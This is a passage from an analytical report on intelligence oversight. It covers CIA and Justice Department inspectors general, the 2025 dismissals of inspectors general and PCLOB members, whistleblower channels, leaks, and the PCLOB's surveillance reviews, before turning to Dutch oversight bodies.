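The inspector general's staff can read the agency's files, question employees and contractors, and open investigations without waiting for the director to ask. They cannot charge anyone with a crime, so they refer possible crimes to the Justice Department. The inspector general must report a particularly serious problem to the director immediately. Under OpenJurist's text of *50 USC 403q*, the director then has seven days to send the report to the intelligence committees, with any comments.

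The director can forbid an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must tell the committees why. *50 U.S. Code § 3033* (Legal Information Institute, 2019) gives the director of national intelligence the same power over the intelligence community's inspector general, a separate official who handles matters that involve several agencies.

Until 1990, the CIA's director could dismiss its inspector general at will, according to *One Lantern in the Darkest Night*, an article on the office's history. The CIA's own account adds that inspectors often went on to jobs in the units they had just inspected, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The Iran-contra investigators concluded that the office had lacked the "manpower, resources, and tenacity" to uncover key facts, in a passage read at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing. The agency had already prepared arguments against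 a statutory inspector general, as shown in its memo *Statutory Inspector General* (1987). Congress created the statutory post in November 1989 but gave it less autonomy than its counterparts at other agencies, according to Kaiser's *Inspector General in the CIA Compared to Other Statutory Inspectors General* (1989).

### The 2004 review of CIA interrogation

The CIA's interrogation program was the hardest test of the new post. In November 2002 the agency's head of operations told the inspector general, John Helgerson, about the program and a prisoner's death. Two months later the head of operations reported that officers had used unauthorized methods on another prisoner. Other employees told Helgerson's office that they feared the agency was violating human rights.

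Helgerson's staff interviewed more than 100 people, collected over 38,000 pages of documents and watched the interrogation videotapes that the CIA later destroyed. Their report, the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Special Review* (2004), describes mock executions and threats with a handgun and a power drill. The staff found that interrogators had applied the waterboard 83 times to one prisoner and 183 times to another, and had used much more water than the Justice Department's lawyers had been led to expect.

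The review concluded that the program had produced useful intelligence, but that it was hard to measure whether particular techniques had produced information that other methods would not have. The Senate committee later found that CIA officers had given Helgerson's office inaccurate information about the program's results, some of which went into the review. His staff could see what interrogators had done from the tapes and cables, but they relied more on the officers for information about what the interrogations had achieved.

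Within weeks of the review, CIA director George Tenet suspended the coercive techniques while lawyers reconsidered them. By May 2005 the Justice Department had approved them again. Prosecutors won a conviction against one CIA contractor, David Passaro, for assaulting a detainee who died in Afghanistan. The leaders of the intelligence committees received the review in 2004, but most members could not read it until 2006, and the public saw a substantial part of it only in 2009. The review slowed the program and created a record for later investigators, but it did not end the program.

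### The 2007 review of national security letters

A national security letter is a demand for phone, email or financial records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. In 2006 Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, to review how the bureau had used them. His staff examined 293 letters from 2003 to 2005, contained in 77 case files at four field offices.

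In a sample covering three years, inspectors found 22 possible violations that the FBI had not reported. *Frequent Errors In FBI's Secret Records Requests* (Solomon and Gellman, 2007) revealed this a few hours before the official release. The whole bureau had identified only 26 over the same period. The sample was too small and too concentrated to give a reliable national rate, but it showed that the FBI was missing most of its own violations.

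The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Use of National Security Letters* (2007) also described more than 700 "exigent letters", in which FBI staff cited an emergency to ask phone companies for records at once and promised that a subpoena would follow. Often there was no emergency and nobody had requested a subpoena. The Federation of American Scientists' *FBI Committed Numerous Violations in Info Requests* quotes Inspector General Glenn Fine's overall judgment that the FBI had committed "serious misuses" of its power to issue national security letters, but no criminal misconduct.

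The Washington Times (2007) reported that the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, called the failures "unacceptable" and ordered corrective measures. The bureau banned exigent letters, built a computer system to prepare and count national security letters, and set up a compliance office. Congress had required a second review, which the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General published as *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008). In it, Fine found significant progress but thought it too early to say whether the changes would work.

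Fine had advantages that Helgerson lacked. Congress had ordered his review in advance, he published most of it, and FBI officials knew he would return a year later to check.

### The CIA director's inquiry into his inspector general

In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, asked an aide, Robert Deitz, to examine Helgerson's office. The *New York Times* reported the inquiry that October. Some CIA officers considered Helgerson's investigators slow and biased against people who had worked on interrogation. Helgerson had also recommended that the agency consider disciplining senior officials, including Tenet, for failures before the September 2001 attacks.

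Frederick Hitz, the CIA's first statutory inspector general, objected that the director should not investigate the inspector general, because the law lets the inspector general investigate the director. Officers need a way to complain about investigations that could ruin their careers, but a panel outside the CIA already handled allegations against inspectors general.

In early 2008 Helgerson agreed to appoint an ombudsman and a quality-control officer, and to record more interviews. These modest changes may have made his investigations fairer. But his staff had learned that an aggressive investigation could lead the director to investigate them, and any caution that resulted would be hard for an outsider to detect.

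### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general. Each received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

Trump fired the inspectors general of four departments that do intelligence work: Defense, State, Energy and Treasury (Daily Herald). The Defense Department's inspector general matters most of these, because the department contains the NSA and several other intelligence agencies. Those agencies have their own inspectors general, who by law pass whistleblower complaints to the Defense Department's office (govinfo). The inspectors general for the CIA and the intelligence community had both left just before Trump took office, so he did not fire them (Defense One, 2025). He kept the Justice Department's inspector general,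 whose office covers the FBI.

James Comer, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, said in December 2024 that some inspectors general were poor and that he was working with the incoming administration to identify them. But the emails did not accuse anyone of poor work. In 2022, after Trump fired inspectors general in his first term, Congress passed a law requiring 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" for each removal, according to Law & Crime.

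Eight of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). But she refused to reinstate them because the president could lawfully fire them again after giving 30 days' notice. She paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to fire members of independent agencies.

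In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The ruling does not obviously settle the inspectors general's case, because they claim only that the president had to give notice and reasons for firing them, not that he could fire them only for wrongdoing. In July Reyes told both sides to prepare for further motions. By then Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general, and his administration had held up funding for the council that coordinates their work, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026).

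Reyes's ruling leaves the 2022 law with little force. The law requires a president to notify Congress a month before removing an inspector general, which gives Congress time to object, but a president who gives no notice may face no consequence beyond a lawsuit over pay.

### The lawful route to Congress

An intelligence employee who wants to give Congress secret information about wrongdoing can submit it to an inspector general as an "urgent concern". The term covers a serious or flagrant abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about policy. The table draws on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* and the law quoted in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from one complainant's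 lawyers.

| Step | Deadline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The employee submits a complaint to the inspector general | None | The employee may fear losing a job or security clearance |
| The inspector general decides whether it appears credible | 14 days | The inspector general may reject it or be unable to decide |
| The director of national intelligence forwards it to the intelligence committees | 7 days | The director may argue that the law does not cover it |
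| If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may go to the committees after getting security instructions from the director | None | The director may not give the instructions |
| The committees decide whether to investigate | None | The majority may dismiss it |

In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. The intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire. Maguire did not forward it within seven days. The Justice Department advised him that he did not have to, because the complaint concerned a diplomatic call by the president, not an intelligence activity or a member of an intelligence agency.

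The department's reading had some support in the wording of the law, but it let the executive branch overrule the inspector general on what Congress should hear. Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed but did not reveal its contents. Adam Schiff, the House committee's chairman, made the dispute public, and the committees received the complaint on 25 September, about six weeks after the officer filed it. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

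Congress later gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The case is still disputed. In April 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released documents that she said exposed a conspiracy behind the impeachment, and her office said Atkinson had "aggressively advanced" the complainant's story (*DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump*, 2026).

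### The complaint about Gabbard's office

A second complaint stalled at a later step. In spring 2025 an intelligence employee alleged that, for political reasons, officials had restricted a highly classified report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. While the employee was completing the submission, Gabbard placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office. Her press secretary said Kirk had found evidence that the office itself was politicized.

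On 6 June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, told the employee that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not determine whether they appeared credible. The employee asked that day for instructions on contacting the committees. Three days later, after receiving new evidence, Johnson decided that the first allegation did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the second. The employee's lawyers say they learned of this decision only in February 2026.

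The inspector general's office asked Gabbard's lawyers about the instructions at least once a month. Gabbard approved sending the complaint to Congress on 30 January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. The Gang of Eight could then read a heavily redacted copy but could not keep it or take notes.

Gabbard's office denied wrongdoing and said the volume of classified material required a long review (Klepper (2026), in *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*). Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, supported part of this account, writing that his office had never received an urgent-concern complaint based on more sensitive intelligence. Gabbard said her acting general counsel had not told her that she owed the employee instructions. According to The Spokesman-Review,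 she said she took "immediate action" once she knew. If so, her own office had failed to pass months of requests on to her.

Republicans and Democrats disagreed about the complaint. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Rick Crawford, who chair the two committees, rejected it as politically motivated. Fox would not have classed it as urgent, though he respected Johnson's decision. Senator Mark Warner said the law had required the director to send the complaint within 21 days, the sum of the two deadlines in the table. Gabbard's lawyers replied that the law sets no deadline for giving security instructions.

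In a letter on 24 February, Warner and Representative Jim Himes wrote that the employee still had no instructions (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). They said Gabbard's office, citing executive privilege, had refused to show the Gang of Eight the underlying intelligence report without redactions. They called the privilege claim unprecedented for such a report.

Two inspectors general had doubts about the allegations, which is good reason to treat the allegations with caution. But the committees could not judge them for eight months, and the official whose office controlled the delay was also a subject of the complaint. A fixed deadline, or a rule that gives another official control of the instructions in such cases, would remove that conflict of interest.

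### Do reforms usually follow leaks?

Employees can also go to journalists, at the risk of prosecution. In the three best-known cases, some overseers already knew about the program.

| Disclosure | Who already knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hersh's article, December 1974 | The CIA had briefed at least one House overseer on its past abuses in 1973 | The Church Committee and, in 1978, FISA |
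| *New York Times* story on warrantless surveillance, December 2005 | Senior members of the intelligence committees and two successive presiding judges of the FISA court | The FISA court took over supervision in 2007, and Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 |
| Edward Snowden's documents, June 2013 | The intelligence committees and the FISA court's judges, but not many other lawmakers | The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 |

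Reporting through lawful channels would probably have achieved little in the Snowden case. Those channels lead to the intelligence committees, which already knew about the bulk collection of phone records and mostly supported it. The FISA court had also approved the program, so officials could have called his complaint a policy disagreement.

A leak does not guarantee reform, and proof seems to matter as much as publicity. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA was building a database of Americans' phone calls with records from three companies. Two of the companies denied it, the newspaper later said it could not confirm their part, and the government confirmed nothing. The bulk collection continued for nine more years. By contrast, the CIA's director confirmed part of Hersh's story in 1974, President Bush acknowledged the warrantless interception the day after the *Times* published,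 and Snowden supplied the court order itself.

Many reforms have also come without a leak. The FBI changed its rules for national security letters after Fine's review, for wiretap applications after the Carter Page review, and for searches of Americans' data after government audits and FISA court rulings. In each case, the FBI had broken rules that its overseers already wanted it to follow. Leaks have mattered more when the few overseers who knew of a program accepted it but the wider public, once informed, did not. A law passed after a leak may still widen the agencies' powers, as Section 702 did.

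Officials say leaks also help the country's enemies. The *Times* held its 2005 story for about a year after officials warned that it would damage security, and Bush called the disclosure "shameful". In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that Snowden had taken 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy, and had done tremendous damage. Barton Gellman, one of the reporters Snowden gave documents to, published a list of factual errors in the committee's summary.

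The evidence of harm is mostly classified, and the same leak has often embarrassed the officials who describe it. Some harm is still likely, because a foreign target who learns how the NSA collects messages can change habits. The harm also differs greatly between documents. The phone-records order contained little that would help foreign spies avoid surveillance, whereas files on operations abroad could help them a good deal. An argument for publishing the order therefore does not justify taking the files on foreign operations.

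### Goldsmith and Glennon

Jack Goldsmith, a lawyer who challenged Bush's surveillance program from inside the Justice Department, argues in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that presidents after 2001 faced more scrutiny than any before them. Reporters exposed secret programs, human rights lawyers sued, judges ruled on detention, and government lawyers and inspectors general examined what the agencies had done. His examples include Helgerson's work on interrogation. None of these people could control the president alone, but each gave the others information to use. In his view, they forced Bush to change his most extreme policies, and President Obama kept many of the rest because courts and Congress had by then accepted them.

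Michael Glennon, a law professor and former counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, explains the same continuity differently. In *National Security and Double Government* (2014), he argues that Congress, the courts and even the president have become largely ceremonial in national security, and that several hundred senior managers of the military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies make most of the decisions. He says elected officials defer to these managers because they know less and fear being blamed for an attack. In his account, Obama kept Bush's policies because the managers had not changed.

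The history of the CIA's interrogation program supports Goldsmith. The agency last used the waterboard in 2003, and the program was much smaller by the time Obama ended it. Surveillance fits Glennon's theory better, since most of Bush's program survived with new legal authority. But the theory does not easily explain why senior officials threatened to resign in March 2004 over a program the White House wanted to continue, or how President Trump could dismiss 17 inspectors general in one evening in 2025.

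Those dismissals are also a problem for Goldsmith's account, which depends partly on officials whom a president can dismiss. He published his book a year before Snowden's disclosures, when the phone-records program was more than ten years old and no reporter had proved that it existed. Without that proof, nobody could challenge the program effectively in court.

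## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Edward Snowden's leak in June 2013 proved that the U.S. government was collecting phone records in bulk, but it did not show whether the program had ever stopped a terrorist. Seven months later, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), whose members had examined the classified evidence, published its findings on this question. The board has produced some of the best public evidence on American surveillance, but for long periods it has had too few members to start an investigation.

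### How the board works

The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that a member may stay for up to a year after a term expires. The chair works full time and the other four members work part time. No more than three members may belong to one party, and the president must consult the other party's leaders in Congress before filling that party's seats.

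Agencies must give the board the documents it needs, including classified ones, and make their employees available for interviews. The board cannot issue subpoenas, but it can ask the attorney general to subpoena people outside the executive branch. In 2015 Congress barred it from obtaining information about covert action.

The board reviews existing programs and advises officials who are drafting counterterrorism policies. Agencies do not have to follow its advice, and they decide which classified details it may publish.

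The board needs three members for a quorum. According to The Record, it cannot open or close a project without one, but its staff can continue work that the members approved earlier.

### From White House office to independent agency

In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that nobody in the government was responsible for checking how the new counterterrorism powers affected civil liberties, and it recommended a board to do so. President George W. Bush set up a panel of officials that August, and in December Congress created the PCLOB inside the Executive Office of the President. Its members served at the president's pleasure.

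The arrangement failed its first serious test in 2007, when administration officials made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report to Congress and deleted a passage on counterterrorism programs that might intrude on civil liberties. Lanny Davis, the board's only Democrat, resigned that May, objecting that the White House and some of his colleagues treated the board as part of the president's staff. Other members had accepted most of the changes, and the White House regarded such editing as normal for one of its own offices, which the board was under the 2004 law.

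Congress rebuilt the board that August as an independent agency within the executive branch. The new law required Senate confirmation for all five members, gave them fixed terms and dropped the statement that they served at the president's pleasure. It also ended the old members' terms in January 2008, before anyone had replaced them.

| Period | State of the board |
|---|---|
| January 2008–August 2012 | No members |
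| August 2012–May 2013 | Four part-time members and no chair |
| May 2013–January 2017 | Quorum |
| January 2017–October 2018 | No quorum |
| October 2018–mid-2021 | Quorum |
| Mid-2021–February 2022 | No quorum |
| February 2022–January 2025 | Quorum |
| January 2025–April 2026 | One member, except for six weeks when a court order restored two others |

The board lacked a quorum for about eight of the eighteen years between January 2008 and April 2026. Both parties contributed. The Senate did not confirm President Bush's nominees, and President Obama named nobody until December 2010, almost two years into his term. Until 2025, presidents and senators disabled the board mainly by leaving seats empty, which did not require anyone to defend a decision.

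### The January 2014 report on phone records

David Medine, the board's first chair under the new law, started work on 29 May 2013, a week before the *Guardian* published the phone-records order. A group of senators soon asked the board to investigate, and Obama met its members in June.

The board received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the Justice Department, and read the FISA court's orders. It also held public sessions with lawyers, technologists and former officials. It let the agencies check its description of the program for accuracy, but did not show them its conclusions in advance. The board found that no FISA court judge had written an opinion explaining the program's legal basis until August 2013, seven years after the court first approved it.

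To test the program's value, the board asked the government for its best cases. Officials had publicly cited 54 terrorism cases in which surveillance had helped, and 12 of them involved the phone records. The board examined what the records had added in each case and whether investigators could have learned the same thing another way.

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In one case in seven years, the records had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He had not been planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the program. The government chose which cases to present and had an incentive to pick impressive ones, so the board's findings are strong evidence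 that the program had achieved little.

The board also calculated how many people a single search could affect. NSA analysts could follow calls three steps out from a suspicious number. If each number has 75 new contacts, the third step alone reaches 75³, or 421,875, numbers. The NSA started from about 300 numbers in 2012, so its store of search results could have included more than 120 million numbers if the results did not overlap.

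Medine and two other members, James Dempsey and Patricia Wald, concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program, and they recommended ending it. They gave four main reasons:

- The records had no connection to a specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- A nation's entire call records could not be "relevant" to an investigation unless the word lost its meaning.
- The law covered existing records, but the orders made phone companies hand over new ones every day.
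- The law let the FBI obtain records, not the NSA.

Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented on both the law and the recommendation. They considered the government's reading reasonable, especially since FISA court judges had repeatedly accepted it, and Brand thought the courts should settle the legal question. They also objected to judging the program only by plots it had uncovered. Phone records can show that a foreign plot has no American participants, which lets investigators look elsewhere, and the records might prove vital after a future attack. The majority replied that the agencies could get most of these benefits by requesting records on particular suspects.

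The board's evidence does not refute the dissenters' argument, because past cases cannot rule out a future benefit. But the same argument would justify keeping almost any database. The program that replaced bulk collection in 2015 provides a further test. In February 2020 the board, by then with different members, reported that the NSA had spent about $100 million on the program over four years and that it had produced 15 intelligence reports. Two of the reports gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those two led to an investigation.

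### Two reports on Section 702

The board's July 2014 report on Section 702 was much more favorable. All five members agreed that the law authorized the program and that its core was constitutional. The board again examined cases and found that Section 702 had first led the government to unknown terrorists or plots in about thirty, and had helped an existing investigation in about twenty. The members used much the same method as in January and reached the opposite result, which makes it harder to dismiss either report as the product of general hostility to surveillance or deference to the agencies.

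The board's members were less confident about Americans' messages. They thought the unknown number collected and the searches for particular Americans brought the program close to the limit of what the Constitution allows. Medine and Wald wanted to require the FISA court's approval for such searches, but the other three members did not.

The board also reasoned that the program's limits on targeting made it "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", and its staff repeated the passage in 2026. This has held up well as a description of whom the NSA could monitor, but it was less useful for predicting what the FBI would do with the stored messages. In 2014 the FBI did not count its searches for Americans, and audits later found that many were improper.

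By September 2023 the members had those audits, and they split 3 to 2 along party lines, though all five wanted Congress to renew the program. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, and her fellow Democrats, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, recommended requiring a FISA court judge to approve searches for information about Americans, except in emergencies or with consent. They found that the government had offered little evidence that the nearly five million FBI searches between 2019 and 2022 were valuable. The Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, thought court approval would be so slow that agents would miss threats, and preferred tighter controls within the FBI.

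The table shows what became of some of the main recommendations.

| Recommendation | Report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| End bulk collection of phone records | January 2014 | Congress ended it in 2015 |
| Let outside lawyers argue before the FISA court | January 2014 | Congress created the amicus role in 2015 |
| Publish the FISA court's important opinions | January 2014 | Congress required this in 2015 |
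| Make NSA and CIA analysts justify searches for Americans in writing | July 2014 | The agencies adopted the rule in 2015 for searches of message contents |
| Measure how many Americans' messages the program collects | July 2014 | In 2017 the director of national intelligence said a reliable estimate was not feasible |
| Require court approval of searches for Americans | September 2023 | A similar proposal failed on a tied House vote in 2024 |

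In February 2016 the board judged that the government had carried out, or made significant progress on, all 22 recommendations from its two 2014 reports. The board was assessing its own success, and "significant progress" is a generous category. The board also cannot take sole credit for the 2015 reforms. A review group chosen by Obama had called for an end to the government's storage of phone records a month before the board did, and a federal appeals court later ruled the program unlawful. The board added a finding on the program's value that officials could not easily dismiss as uninformed.

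The board has been less effective where the agencies kept its findings secret. After years of work on surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which the FISA court does not supervise, the board published only a short general report in April 2021. Its detailed study of XKEYSCORE, an NSA system for searching intercepted data, stayed classified. Board member Travis LeBlanc complained that his colleagues had not investigated the system thoroughly, but outsiders could not judge whether he was right.

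### The removals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed Felten and LeBlanc, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. They refused, and Trump removed them. He had nominated both in 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. He also removed Franklin, who had already planned to leave. The fifth seat was vacant, so only Williams remained.

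Felten and LeBlanc sued in February, alleging that the sole purpose of the removals was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy. The government gave no reason for the removals, so the allegation rests mainly on their effect.

The case went to Judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's alert list as a FISA court judge. On 21 May he ruled that the removals were unlawful and ordered the board to treat both men as members. Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court voids termination of directors* quotes his reasoning that the board's "structure and function" showed that Congress had meant to restrict the president's power to remove its members.

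Their return lasted less than six weeks. On 1 July a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington suspended Walton's order while it considered the government's appeal. In October the court postponed the case to await the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported.

In *Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by 6 votes to 3 that Congress could not stop the president from firing without cause members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The appeal over the board then resumed. *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported on the hearings of 17 November. The D.C. Circuit's list of recorded arguments shows that a new panel of Judges Henderson, Pillard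 and Edwards heard the case. The panel had announced no decision by early December.

### Can Congress protect a board that only advises?

The statute does not explicitly require the president to have a reason for removing a member. Felten and LeBlanc must therefore show that Congress implicitly restricted removal and that the Constitution allows the restriction.

On the first point, they rely on the 2007 law. They argue that Congress gave members fixed, staggered terms and deleted the reference to the president's "pleasure" to free them from his control, according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). The government draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. It finds it implausible that Congress would rewrite the statute so extensively without stating such an important restriction, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells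 appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members* (2025).

The D.C. Circuit panel that suspended Walton's order sided with the government in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The panel explained that Congress must normally use very clear language to limit the president's power of removal. The Supreme Court has inferred a limit only for bodies that decide cases, such as a commission that ruled on war claims, whereas the PCLOB analyzes and advises. A fixed term is not enough to establish a limit either, because the Supreme Court held in 1897 that the president could dismiss US attorneys despite their four-year terms.

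This is the weaker part of the members' case. Congress plainly wanted a more independent board after Davis resigned, but it did not give members the explicit protection from removal that it had given officials at many other agencies. The best reply is that a body that examines the president's own programs needs protection from him for the same reason a tribunal does, but the courts have not yet extended the exception that far.

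The board's lack of power helps the members more on the constitutional question. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court based its decision on the FTC's power to issue binding rules, decide cases and sue in federal court. The justices did not fully define executive power, but they said an agency exercises it when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". The PCLOB does not regulate anyone. Chief Justice John Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

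But Roberts added that Congress may not "foist those agencies upon the President", and the PCLOB sits in the executive branch and advises both the President and Congress. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that his examples of offices without executive power were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. *Slaughter* also overruled the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of expert boards with little executive power from removal. The appeals court could avoid the constitutional question by ruling that the PCLOB's statute doesn't protect its members from removal.

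A victory would not restore the board's quorum. Under the terms set out by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), Felten could serve until 29 January 2026 at the latest, while LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028. LeBlanc and Williams would still be one member short unless the Senate confirmed someone else.

Congress could write an explicit protection against removal into the statute, but it might be invalid under *Slaughter*. Congress could also move the board into the legislative branch, where Congress's own auditors already work. That would fit Roberts's description better, though agencies might be less willing to consult part of Congress while drafting a policy. A simpler change would be to let fewer members start an investigation. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as a way for Congress to limit a regulator that the president controls. But a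 quorum rule gives the president more power over a body that investigates the government, because he can stop new investigations by removing members.

### What one member and a staff produced

On 2 April 2026, the board's staff published a report on Section 702, less than three weeks before it was due to expire. They could do so because the board had approved the project in December 2024, when it still had a quorum, weeks before the removals. In October 2024, the members had also adopted a policy on what the board could do without a quorum. No board with a quorum voted on the report, and Williams is the only member listed in it.

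The report shows that a depleted board can still be useful. The staff had access to classified information, corresponded with the agencies and gave the White House and Congress a longer, secret version of the report. They published figures that help outsiders follow the program, such as the number of FBI searches of Americans' data, which fell. They also reported that the NSA had followed its targeting rules at least 99.82 percent of the time from 2021 to 2024, and the FBI at least 99.96 percent.

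But the staff examined only what had changed since 2023, and their report has no chapter of recommendations. It introduces some conclusions with "PCLOB assesses", although the board as a body had assessed nothing. The staff praised the reforms of 2024, but worried that agents might be searching too little and questioned whether the government was using the data enough to vet foreign travelers. These concerns are reasonable, but the three members who had called for court approval in 2023 were no longer on the board to respond.

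The report appeared sixteen days after the FISA court's secret opinion of March 2026, in which the judge reportedly objected to filtering tools at several agencies. A board with a quorum could have opened an investigation into the opinion. The staff can only continue projects that began before the removals, so the board will have less to examine as those projects end.

### Why Europe relied on the board

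European Union law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The EU's highest court struck down two agreements on transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. To make a third agreement possible, President Biden issued an order in October 2022 that limited surveillance and created a new body to hear Europeans' complaints. He asked the PCLOB to check whether the agencies had changed their rules to comply and to review the complaints process every year. The European Commission cited this role when it approved the third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

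Peter Swire, a privacy scholar, told the appeals court that American officials had stressed the board's independence in those negotiations and in European courts. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Swire Submits Amicus Brief*, his brief cites a US government estimate that the framework applies to $7 trillion in annual trade. In the removal case, the government now argues that the president may dismiss the members at will.

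In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework, but it based its ruling on the facts of 2023, when the board had a quorum. The Commission can still suspend its approval if American protections weaken. In considering whether to do so, it would have to decide whether a board with one member can still do the reviews the Commission had counted on.

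## British, Canadian and Dutch oversight bodies

Most American oversight bodies ask an agency for records and rely on its staff to find them. Dutch reviewers can search the agencies' computer systems themselves. In Canada, judges have learned from reviewers' published reports what the security service left out of its warrant applications. Britain has a parliamentary committee, judges who approve warrants, inspectors and a complaints tribunal.

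### The Dutch board and review committee

The Netherlands has a civilian intelligence agency, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. Under a law that took effect in May 2018, a minister must authorize intrusive methods such as wiretaps and hacking. A three-member board, the TIB, then decides whether the authorization is lawful, and its refusal blocks the operation. The TIB assessed 4,445 requests in 2024 and more in 2025. It approves about 96 percent, according to Dutch News (2025). As with the FISA court, a high approval rate is weak evidence of how strict the board is.

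A separate review committee, the CTIVD, checks operations while they are running and afterwards. CTIVD's *Annual report 2022* (2023) describes the committee's access to the agencies' information as unrestricted. Its staff can search the agencies' systems themselves instead of waiting for someone to produce a record. The committee's investigations usually end in recommendations, but its decisions on complaints bind the minister, as CTIVD's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) explains.

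Seven months after the 2018 law took effect, the CTIVD reported that the agencies had not built essential safeguards into their procedures and technology. The committee said the lack of required internal controls kept it from supervising effectively (Dutch News, *Watchdog says security services risk breaking phone tap laws*, 2018). Direct access is of limited use if the agency has not set up the checks and records a reviewer needs.

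In June 2022 the CTIVD upheld a complaint from Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, and ordered the agencies to delete five bulk datasets that they had kept too long. Bulk datasets are large collections of data, mostly about people who are not targets. Five years after certain kinds of surveillance end, the MIVD must consider whether it can tell the person concerned. CTIVD (2024) found that it had long neglected this duty.

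When the committee reviewed bulk datasets again in 2026, it found that too many people had access to too much data, that the agencies kept data too long and that they used some of it for forbidden purposes, according to Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026). The responsible ministers acknowledged the problems and blamed them partly on data and safeguards being scattered across many systems. They added that the agencies themselves had reported several incidents to the CTIVD. So even reviewers with direct access learn about some problems from the agencies, and problems can remain unfixed after repeated findings.

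### The complaint of delay

The Dutch agencies complained that prior approval was too slow for investigating foreign hackers. A hacker can move to a new server within hours, and the agencies could need new authorization from the minister and the TIB to follow. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the 2018 law had made the agencies less effective, partly because the government had underestimated how much work it would take to implement.

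A temporary law that took effect in July 2024 moved some of the checking from the TIB to the CTIVD. In investigations of countries with offensive cyber programs, the agencies can follow a known target to a new server without first getting new approval from the TIB. The CTIVD monitors these operations and can order the agencies to stop them and destroy the data. The law also allows longer retention of bulk datasets and lets ministers appeal binding decisions to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

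Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 in protest at the bill, which took away much of the board's role in judging the technical risks of hacking. Supporters could answer that the CTIVD gained the power to stop operations. The new arrangement is faster, but it works only if the CTIVD notices a bad operation in time, whereas the TIB sees every request that must by law be submitted to it. Some harm, such as damage to a hacked company's network, is also hard to undo. The law expires after four years, and the CTIVD and the TIB have been advising on a permanent revision.

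### How Canadian judges learned what they had not been told

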